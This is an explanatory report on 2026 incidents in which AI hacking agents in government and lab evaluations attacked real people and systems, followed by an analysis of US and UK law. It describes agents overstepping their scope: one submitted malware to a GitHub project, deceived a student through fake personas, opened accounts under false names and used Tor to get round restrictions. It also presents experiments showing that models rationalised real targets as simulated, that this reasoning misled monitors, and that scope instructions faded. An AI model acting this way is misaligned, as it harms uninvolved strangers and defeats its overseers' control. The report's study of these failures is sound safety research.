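Demir faced two apparently experienced developers who gave detailed technical reasons why he was wrong. He told Reuters that their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He was also looking for work, and employers might read the exchange on the site, so a false accusation could have hurt his chances of getting a job. He tested the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him evaluate it. Both checks supported his warning, and he stood by it.

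Demir's caution also protected his own computer. The Hacker News reports that the person who had warned about the pull request ran a suspicious-looking script from the agent's prompt injection in an isolated environment. SC Media identifies that person as Demir. The script gave the agent brief control of the environment. The agent surveyed the system and planted a program to search for GitHub credentials, but it never retrieved anything the program collected. If Demir had run the script directly on his own computer, the agent would probably have gained access to his files and logins.

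The Hacker News and SC Media differ on the order of events. The Hacker News places the test before Demir's public warning. SC Media reports that he found the prompt injection while investigating the pull request, and that he ran code after the agent's replies had made him doubt himself. He may have tested more than one piece of code. In both accounts, the agent ran code in a member of the public's environment without permission.

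Demir thought he had caught a human hacker and was shocked when AISI contacted him. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agent had gone beyond autonomous hacking to "interactive deception". The agent read Demir's objections and answered them, whereas the phishing studies at universities sent each person a fixed message.

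### The maintainer's part

Reuters couldn't reach myNetwork's creator, so much less is known about how its maintainer experienced the attack. The maintainer saw one stranger offer a useful bug fix, another call it malware, and a third vouch for it, and had to decide whom to believe. Two of the three strangers were the same AI agent, which also targeted the maintainer with private messages.

The maintainer eventually agreed with Demir and closed the pull request "for security reasons". GitHub had also put the automatic checks on hold because the change came from a first-time contributor, and nobody had released them.

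In August, AISI wrote that a human maintainer had caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. The maintainer did refuse it, but Reuters' reconstruction shows that Demir raised the alarm. This affects how safe the test was, because a tester might reasonably expect a project's maintainer to review a proposed change, but can't expect a student in Texas to come across it while looking for something to put on his résumé. Nobody can know whether the maintainer would have spotted the dropper without him. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

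Reuters compared the method with the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which spies got into US government networks through tampered software. The comparison is fair for the technique, but it probably exaggerates how many people this attack could have reached, because Järviniemi and colleagues indicate that few people had downloaded each release of the project. The attack still put those people and the maintainer in danger.

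### What agents did in the other runs

In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent used GitHub as a relay for controlling its attack and put the same malicious installer into 145 repositories, or project folders. The installer ran inside at least 53 temporary environments belonging to Dependabot, a GitHub service that automatically updates the outside software a project uses. The Hacker News reports that AISI found no sign of the installer getting out of these environments, and that GitHub expects code to run there and doesn't consider this a security flaw.

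The same agent published a credential for its GitHub account so that agents in other runs could use it. After three of them did, it left a note on how to share the account. AISI had given these agents the same challenge in separate runs and had not told them to cooperate. GitHub suspended the account, and SC Media reports that an agent submitted an appeal to get it back. GitHub's staff may have been unable to tell that the appeal came from an AI agent in a government test.

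GPT-5.6 Sol did not write to any developers, as far as the published accounts show. It opened accounts with six companies that provide internet addresses and connections, and got past four CAPTCHAs. According to iTnews, it then made a malicious server in AISI's sandbox reachable from the public internet. The server was meant to attack a machine in the range, but the attack failed because of a technical mistake. Agents in four Mythos 5 runs also connected their attack tools to the internet through public services.

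These acts were less serious than the attack on myNetwork because the agents were still trying to break into AISI's own simulation. But the agents opened accounts under false pretences and used other companies' systems in an attack. Even if the test did them little harm, none of those companies had agreed to take part in it, and a count of people deceived would leave them out.

### What the prompt allowed

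The agents' prompt named the networks they could attack and some systems they couldn't, but it set no rules for the internet and didn't forbid deceiving people. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that the prompt was the main limit on the agents' behaviour, because the classifiers were off and no second model approved their actions. This is largely right for outsiders, such as developers on GitHub, who had only the prompt and the model's safety training to protect them. AISI's own systems were better protected, because each agent's virtual machine kept it away from the rest of the institute's network.

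A penetration tester would have treated anyone not on the list of targets as off limits, including the maintainer of myNetwork, and AISI intended the list to be read that way.

But AISI had also given the agents internet access and expected them to use it, so it approved of their using some systems that weren't on the target list, such as GitHub to download tools. The prompt didn't define the limits of permitted use, so the agents had to work out that they could download programs and read developers' pages but not open accounts or write to developers. Most people would see the difference between downloading a program and sending someone malware. It is less obvious that opening an account under an invented name is off limits, and an explicit rule would have helped.

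A list of forbidden systems can also mislead, because it can't name everyone on the internet. A reader who treats it as complete may conclude that they are allowed to attack anyone it leaves out.

In some runs, AISI also gave agents working on DL-v2 the prompt written for DL-v1. Chaos Labs reports that this error marked the intended way into the network as out of scope. An agent that obeyed the prompt therefore couldn't solve the task as designed. AISI found that some agents concluded there was no solution within the permitted scope.

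The wrong prompt can't explain everything AISI saw, because in some runs the agents went beyond their limits despite having the right instructions. AISI believes that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. OpenAI's July test offers some support, since the agents' message board in that test began with an agent that had decided its task was impossible. AISI also blamed the persistence of the models, which kept looking for ways to complete their tasks, including deceiving people.

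Clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of this behaviour, as AISI has said, but perhaps not all of it. In AISI's later experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 sometimes continued a simulated version of the attack despite a written note against doing so.

Willison, a software developer, was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open connection and no active classifiers attacked real targets. AISI had not expected anything so extensive or severe, but it already knew about the weakness in its network controls. According to The Hacker News, a plan to limit agents to approved websites had been pending since April because AISI had given priority to building harder ranges.

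That decision is easier to criticise than AISI's failure to predict exactly what Mythos 5 would do, because the institute had spent those months making its tests more demanding while putting off work that would have contained them. A simple list of approved sites might not have protected the maintainer, though. GitHub would probably have been on the list, since it hosts many of the tools that agents need, so AISI would also have had to stop the agents from opening accounts and posting there.

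### How AISI found out and whom it told

On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The myNetwork agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request.

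AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also suspended its staff's access to Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI responded quickly once the alert came, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, and outsiders had been exposed for up to three days by then. Demir probably knew that something was wrong before AISI did, because after his warning the agent denied it, introduced a second persona and replaced its code, which is a lot to do in the hour between the alert and the shutdown.

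The alert also depended partly on luck. AISI's monitoring was general security software that looked for unusual traffic and wasn't designed to recognise an agent going beyond its task. It flagged an agent that was trying to hide, but agents that used GitHub over an ordinary connection would have been much harder to pick out, because AISI expected agents to visit such sites. Staff reconstructed the rest of the unsanctioned activity by reviewing the records over the following hours and days.

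AISI told GitHub about the agents' activity before publishing anything. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. The two organisations removed material that the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. AISI also informed Anthropic, OpenAI and other affected parties. SC Media lists both Demir and the maintainer among the people AISI contacted, though the published accounts don't give the dates of contact.

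On 4 August, a week after the alert, AISI published a summary and a 35-page technical report numbered INC-2026-07-28-01. It left out the names of the people and projects.

Demir encountered the agent before he had heard of the test, and archived messages supported his account. GitHub also told Reuters that it had suspended the fake accounts for deception and hacking. Demir's account would make it hard to dismiss AISI's case as a stunt. Some commentators questioned whether the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier were a stunt to show off their new models, according to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service.

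AISI then looked for earlier cases it might have missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 past evaluation transcripts, containing nearly four million messages. It also asked METR for an independent review, which was still under way in October. Until METR reports, most of what the public knows about the agents' actions comes from AISI's examination of its own records, although Reuters has confirmed the exchange with Demir.

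### Whether anyone was harmed

In August, AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". The technical report also qualified the claim, limiting it to the best of AISI's knowledge. On 23 October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) dropped the qualification and wrote that "no real-world harm was caused".

The August statement fits the known facts if harm means lasting damage to computers or data. The maintainer rejected the code, the agent collected no credentials from Demir's test environment, and nobody has reported a loss. AISI also acknowledged that some of the agents' actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances.

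Research ethics defines harm more broadly. The Common Rule's definition of minimal risk covers discomfort as well as injury, and critics of the Minnesota experiment counted the maintainers' wasted time as a harm. By that standard, the October statement is wrong. Demir lost time he had meant to spend looking for work, and two false identities contradicted him in public until he doubted his own judgement. The maintainer had to deal with a malicious contribution and the argument around it. GitHub's staff had to suspend accounts and help clean up.

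These harms were modest compared with what a successful attack could have done, and the distress is hard to measure. Demir described shock and self-doubt but reported no lasting effect, and the two developers haven't said publicly how they were affected. Still, AISI's wording in October implies that they lost nothing, and AISI isn't in the best position to decide that for them.

The developers also lost some privacy, because the agent had gathered information about them and its transcripts became evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues explain that a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the originals, while a larger group received versions with sensitive details removed. AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR. These restrictions are sensible, and nobody could investigate the attack without the records, but people at several organisations have still read material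 about developers who had nothing to do with the test.

AISI left out names, but Reuters identified the project on 20 August, and SC Media printed the maintainer's GitHub username. Demir had chosen to give an interview, but there is no sign that the maintainer, whom Reuters could not reach, had agreed to any publicity.

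## What the models took to be real and permitted: analyses from August to October 2026

Testers rely partly on instructions to control what an agent attacks. If an agent attacks strangers only because it mistakenly thinks they are simulated or that the testers have allowed it, clearer instructions should correct this. If it would attack them anyway, testers also need containment and live monitoring. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and AISI both ran experiments to find out which was the case. The results varied between models, and for Mythos 5 they also depended on how recently someone had given the instruction.

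At first, the two organisations had little evidence beyond the models' written reasoning. AISI's August report, which Willison quotes, left it uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was acting against real people. iTnews reported that the agent had concluded that GitHub was "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures, based on Claude repeatedly calling the internet a simulation in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It now found both biased reasoning, meaning that Claude read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that Claude was willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

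Neither organisation is a neutral investigator, and METR's findings on both sets of incidents are still to come.

### Replaying a run with different evidence

The most informative experiments used resampling. Researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen action, change something the model has seen, and let the model continue from there. Because a model's responses vary, they repeat this many times and count how often it takes the harmful step. Another language model makes up the results of the tested model's commands, so nothing reaches the internet.

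For example, at action 67 of the PyPI run, Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading its malicious package. Anthropic's researchers could add signs of a real server to the text just before that point and see whether the model still went ahead.

AISI applied a variation of this method to its own incident and published the results on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code to the maintainer, and edited the summary that the harness had substituted for the older part of the run. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, and let each replay continue for up to 50 turns.

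A replay starts with a model already deep into an attack, and the model may continue partly because of what it has already done. Replays therefore show how hard it is to stop an attack, but not how often a model would start one.

### Evidence that the target was real

Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet when it saw them out of context. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each command's output from the PyPI run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly made that judgement only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

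The model's answers also changed as the attack went on. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it had committed to the upload, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

At action 67, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, about as often as without those signs.

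An unambiguous statement worked better. When researchers added a line identifying the server as a live host on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This suggests that it would avoid a target it could not dismiss as simulated, but real servers don't normally carry such a statement.

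The internal research model did more to find out where it was. After its assigned target shut down automatically partway through the run, the model used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and it did so again in 75% of replays.

Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had originally recognised a real company and stopped. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have gone on attacking indefinitely.

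AISI's replays of the attack on the maintainer were more worrying. Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope once its summary included about four clarifications, but it continued the attack in every replay even with all 16. AISI counted the attack as continuing even if the model only prepared its next harmful step, so not every replay ended with malicious code reaching the maintainer. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays of this case, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

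AISI found a similar mismatch between words and actions in five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the mismatch almost disappeared for three of the five when AISI asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether anyone would be harmed.

### Bad reasons for attacking a real person

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, given in about 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, but human programmers who use Claude as an assistant have such files too.

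In 17% of answers, Mythos 5 justified attacking an outsider by arguing that a proper exercise would never authorise such an attack, so the person must have been planted as part of the exercise.

The researchers think this is motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing a task influences what the model concludes. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, because less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors. The researchers also point out that every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence, because they knew the maintainer was real and may have been less likely to notice invalid arguments for that conclusion.

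Anthropic looked for further evidence with tools that translate Mythos 5's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, the tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools' output can be made up.

Biased reasoning can also mislead the software meant to catch it. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads records after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's view that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour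 in AISI's test immediately. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions during a run, did catch the behaviour from its own incidents.

### Notice that the attack was not permitted

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When researchers paused its attack to question it, it said 89% of the time that the target was a real company and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It generally assumed that the company had an arrangement with the exercise's organisers, because the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional target's name. When asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no such permission.

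Anthropic then replayed the moments around the attack with different additions to the record:

| Addition | Replays with any action against the company | Replays with more than reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| Banner on the company's system saying access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

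"More than reading" covers changing data, scanning the system and trying to get past a login. The registration record made little difference because Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real. Telling it that it had no permission made a large difference, which is the best evidence from any of the incidents that a properly stated scope could have prevented an attack. Testers can write the operator's note themselves, without relying on strangers to put up a banner.

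Mythos 5 also responded to instructions, but the effect wore off quickly. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one more turn of its own work, and in 40% after three turns. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A scope instruction at the top of the prompt might therefore have little influence 30 hours later, so testers may need to repeat it.

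In September, AISI tested the effect of a clearer scope on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Another language model simulated the network, GitHub and the people on it. AISI ran each exercise five times, with the cyber classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer exercises.

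The instructions listed the networks that were in scope. For the ten exercises that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, AISI added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. In July, AISI had already meant its list of targets to be read this way, so it could easily have added the sentence then. But an evaluator with thousands of runs could not accept a failure rate of 8%, even if ordinary exercises provoke fewer attacks than these ten.

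In the same ten exercises, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator's permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The harness always sent the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Souly and colleagues found that the model took this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. The operator had no right to approve an attack on somebody else's project, but the testers could have used the questions to say no if the reply had not been automatic.

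AISI also gave Mythos 5 a much blunter instruction by adding a section to the summary, on top of the 16 clarifications, that told it not to attack. The model continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%. The summary also contained statements that conflicted with this instruction, and a model might give more weight to an order in the operator's prompt. Still, this is the clearest case of a model attacking someone despite an instruction in its own notes to leave them alone.

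Models also need a way to end a broken task. Anthropic told the internal research model that it could do this with a command and would not be penalised. In replays from the point where its target had gone down, the model quit within four turns every time. When it was told this later, while it was deciding whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays. In the January incident, Claude Opus 4.6 had such a command and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working.

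### How often models attack in full simulations

Anthropic also ran simulations from the beginning, using exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%.

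These percentages don't predict how often the models would attack real people. The language model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tests create similar conditions. In every harmful run, the model also correctly expressed the view that the people or systems were fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it thought the systems were real but the people were bots or actors.

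Testers can't safely dismiss an attack just because the model called its target fake. A model that has correctly recognised a simulation may behave differently on the real internet, but Mythos 5 said the same about real people in July. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat attacks on supposedly fake targets as important evidence of a fault in the model.

For its October analysis, AISI ran eight models through its 100 exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

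| Model | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are far lower than in Anthropic's simulations, partly because AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code, while Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity. The exercises differed too.

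A model may have a low attack rate because of practical obstacles rather than because it respected the limits. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 didn't attack, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5, like Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to get an email account. GPT-5.5 might attack more often if those obstacles were easier to overcome.

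The newer Claude models may also have behaved well because they knew what AISI was testing. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The newer models considered this much more often. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if they took the test for an ordinary hacking exercise.

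GPT-6 Astra probably has the opposite problem. It stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which may have made it more willing to attack. Some of its reasons were wrong. For example, it once miscounted a 64-character string as 63 and took this as a sign that the data was synthetic. In OpenAI's own alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's findings, because AISI tested for one particular kind of attack.

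Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made the bias worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them partly on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and it chose the version trained without them, which its employees found much more usable. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training a wider range of tasks meant to teach appropriate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy's median score was 2, compared with 4 for the finished Mythos 5.

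## How the law treats unauthorised access that no person intended

As far as anyone knows, no person wanted any of the 2026 attacks on outsiders. When asked, Claude Opus 4.7 usually said that the company sharing a fictional target's name was real, but nobody at Anthropic noticed the attack until Anthropic searched its records in July. Hacking offences in the United States and Britain depend mostly on what a person intended or knew, so a conviction for an accidental attack looks unlikely in either country. Victims have better prospects in civil claims, some of which require only carelessness or a broken agreement. But for a company that lost little, suing may cost more than it could recover.

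### The American statute, applied to one company

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984 and has widened since. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a ruling from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lists what a victim must prove in a typical case:

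1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorisation to do so, or went beyond it.
3. The defendant obtained information as a result.
4. The information came from a "protected" computer.
5. One or more people lost at least $5,000 within a year.

A prosecutor can charge the basic offence without proving the $5,000 loss.

Most of this list is easy to apply to the company with the shared name. Irregular could authorise attacks on its simulated network, but only the company could authorise an attack on its systems, and nobody had asked it. Opus 4.7 assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, but that assumption doesn't amount to permission. A defendant might reply that a web page with no login is open to everyone. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 case about public profiles, the same court doubted that collecting data from such pages broke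 the CFAA. That reasoning would be hard to extend to a database of the company's live data.

Claude downloaded user data in bulk, so it obtained information. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, and a business's web server easily qualifies.

The loss is less certain, because nobody has published a figure. Under the statute, loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost while service is interrupted. In Amazon's case, the trial judge counted the hours that Amazon's employees had spent building tools to block an AI assistant, and the Ninth Circuit didn't rule on that part of the decision. On this approach, a small company could reach $5,000 fairly quickly. At $100 an hour, it would need to spend 50 hours finding out what Claude had copied, replacing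 the passwords and restoring the deleted records.

### Intent and the Morris worm

The company would have most difficulty proving that the access was intentional. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet connection. This suggests that Anthropic's staff believed Claude could reach only simulated machines, which it had permission to attack. A person who means to break into a simulated server does not, in the ordinary sense, intend to enter a real one without authorisation.

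Claude's own beliefs probably can't supply the missing intent. The Ninth Circuit described the AI assistant in Amazon's case as "a tool, not a person" under the statute. A court that took the same view of Claude would have to find intent among Anthropic's or Irregular's staff, however often Claude said its target was real.

Some lawyers think the CFAA could apply anyway. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points to an experiment that went wrong in 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet to show that the network's security was weak. He designed it to spread without attracting attention. The program checked whether each machine already had a copy, but Morris made it copy itself anyway one time in seven, in case administrators had set their machines to falsely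 report having one.

Morris's program copied itself far too often, and computers at universities, military sites and research centres crashed or became unusable. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that he had never intended any damage. In 1991 the appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to harm them.

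The case resembles an AI test in that Morris was doing an experiment, his program acted without further direction from him, and the results were much worse than he expected. But he had built the program to enter other people's computers, and it did. Anthropic and Irregular wanted Claude to enter a fictional company's computers. The *Morris* decision defeats a tester's argument that nobody meant to cause damage, but not the argument that nobody meant to access the real company's systems.

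Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 civil case in which a manufacturer's remote software update had unintentionally damaged a car's system. The court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent, but here too the manufacturer had meant to send its update to the car.

They rely mainly on a part of the CFAA that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switched off a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to outside networks. A jury might well agree, and deleting records counts as damage. But under the words they quote, the access itself must be intentional, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that recklessly running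 an agent amounts to intending what it does. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

A prosecutor might also argue wilful blindness, the doctrine that people can't escape a knowledge requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird distinguishes between a user who tells an agent to hack a stranger, a user whose vague instructions predictably lead to hacking, and hacking that nobody could have expected. The firm thinks intent would be very hard to prove in the last case unless the operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or given the agent too much access.

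Anthropic had disabled the classifiers, and for months it held records of the attack that nobody had read. No published evidence suggests that it avoided the records for fear of what they contained, which would be different from merely failing to read them. OpenAI's position is weaker because its staff had seen warning signs since late May and restarted the tests within days of the early July outage. But they had fixed the flaw they knew about, which suggests that they wrongly thought they had solved the problem.

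Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order doesn't create a new offence or change what prosecutors must prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced a model's safeguards, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision, because such a record can help rebut a claim of recklessness.

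### Who "accesses" a website when an agent acts

Before a court considers intent, it must decide who accessed the computer. The Ninth Circuit addressed this question on 4 August 2026 in Amazon's case against Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can find and buy goods for a user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026 the trial judge issued a preliminary injunction to keep the assistant out of the store while the case continues. The appeals court cancelled the injunction because it found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers.

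The court examined the route the data took. When a user asked the assistant to find something, the browser on the user's computer requested pages from Amazon. The assistant sent screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

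The judges had two further reasons for this conclusion. If Perplexity was breaking the law, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an AI tool. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

This reasoning gives little protection to a company that runs an agent on its own machines. In an evaluation, no customer is using the agent. The tester writes the prompt, the harness runs the model's commands on the tester's computer, and that computer contacts the target. If the person who uses an agent is the one who accesses the website, then in an evaluation that person is the tester. The judges' worry about innocent shoppers wouldn't apply either, and breaking into a stranger's database is the conduct they said Congress passed the CFAA to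 prevent.

Law firms see similar limits to the ruling. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the sites their agents visit. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that a company could still be liable if it controlled its agent more closely. OpenAI ran its July test in its own research environment, so it would have trouble using the ruling to deny that it accessed other people's systems, but it could still deny intent.

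The company with the shared name would face a more complicated argument, because Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt while Irregular supplied the connected machines. Anthropic could argue that it only sent instructions to another firm's computer, as Perplexity did. But Perplexity's customers had asked the assistant to visit Amazon, and nobody at Irregular had asked Claude to visit the real company. The court left open whether a company could control an agent in a way that meant the company itself gained access. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman calls the point at which a provider becomes legally responsible an "undefined and currently invisible line".

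The ruling also covers California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The words about causing access seem to fit an AI tester better than anything in the federal law, but the judges treated Amazon's federal and state claims alike because both depended on which person was responsible. The judges were only predicting whether Amazon would win, based on the facts so far, and they expressly left open other claims, such as negligence.

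### The Computer Misuse Act in Britain

Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, is even harder to apply to an accident. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if they make a computer do something intending to gain access to a program or data, and they know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) doubts that OpenAI had the necessary intent.

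Suppose a London firm had run the test that led Claude to the company with the shared name. Its staff would have intended to access only simulated machines whose owner had agreed, so they would not be guilty under section 1 if they thought the agent was offline. But section 1 doesn't require an intention to access any particular computer, so staff might be guilty if they told an agent to break into whatever it could find on the internet.

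Section 3 looks more promising, because it covers some reckless acts. It applies to a person who does or causes an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, and who intends to impair the computer or its data or is reckless about doing so. Claude deleted records, which could count as impairing the reliability of data or hindering access to it. A tester who knew that a connection might be open and ran a hacking agent anyway might well be reckless about the damage.

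But section 3 also requires the person to know, at the time, that the act is unauthorised, and recklessness is enough only for the impairment. The London staff would not have known that the agent was attacking the real company, so they couldn't have known that the attack was unauthorised. Section 3ZA, added later to cover serious damage to matters such as human welfare and national security, has the same knowledge requirement.

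A negligent tester therefore falls outside both sections, and many reckless testers probably do too. That would change if staff saw the agent attacking a stranger and let it continue, because they would know what it was doing. They might also be guilty if they strongly suspected an attack and chose not to check.

AISI's case is slightly different, because its staff intended the agents to use the internet. They knew the agents would contact other people's computers, but expected them to do so in permitted ways, such as downloading tools. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and nothing published suggests that anyone there knew of an unauthorised act and allowed it to continue. This analysis leaves aside AISI's special position as a state body.

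Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause harm online should be an offence. A recklessness offence would cover a tester who knew of a serious risk to strangers and took it without good reason. A negligence offence could also cover an engineer who made an honest mistake when configuring a network. Parliament could limit the offence to recklessness and leave ordinary mistakes to the civil courts.

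### Carelessness and California's AB 316

A negligence claim in California does not require intent to hack. A California Legislature analysis quotes the state's basic rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care.

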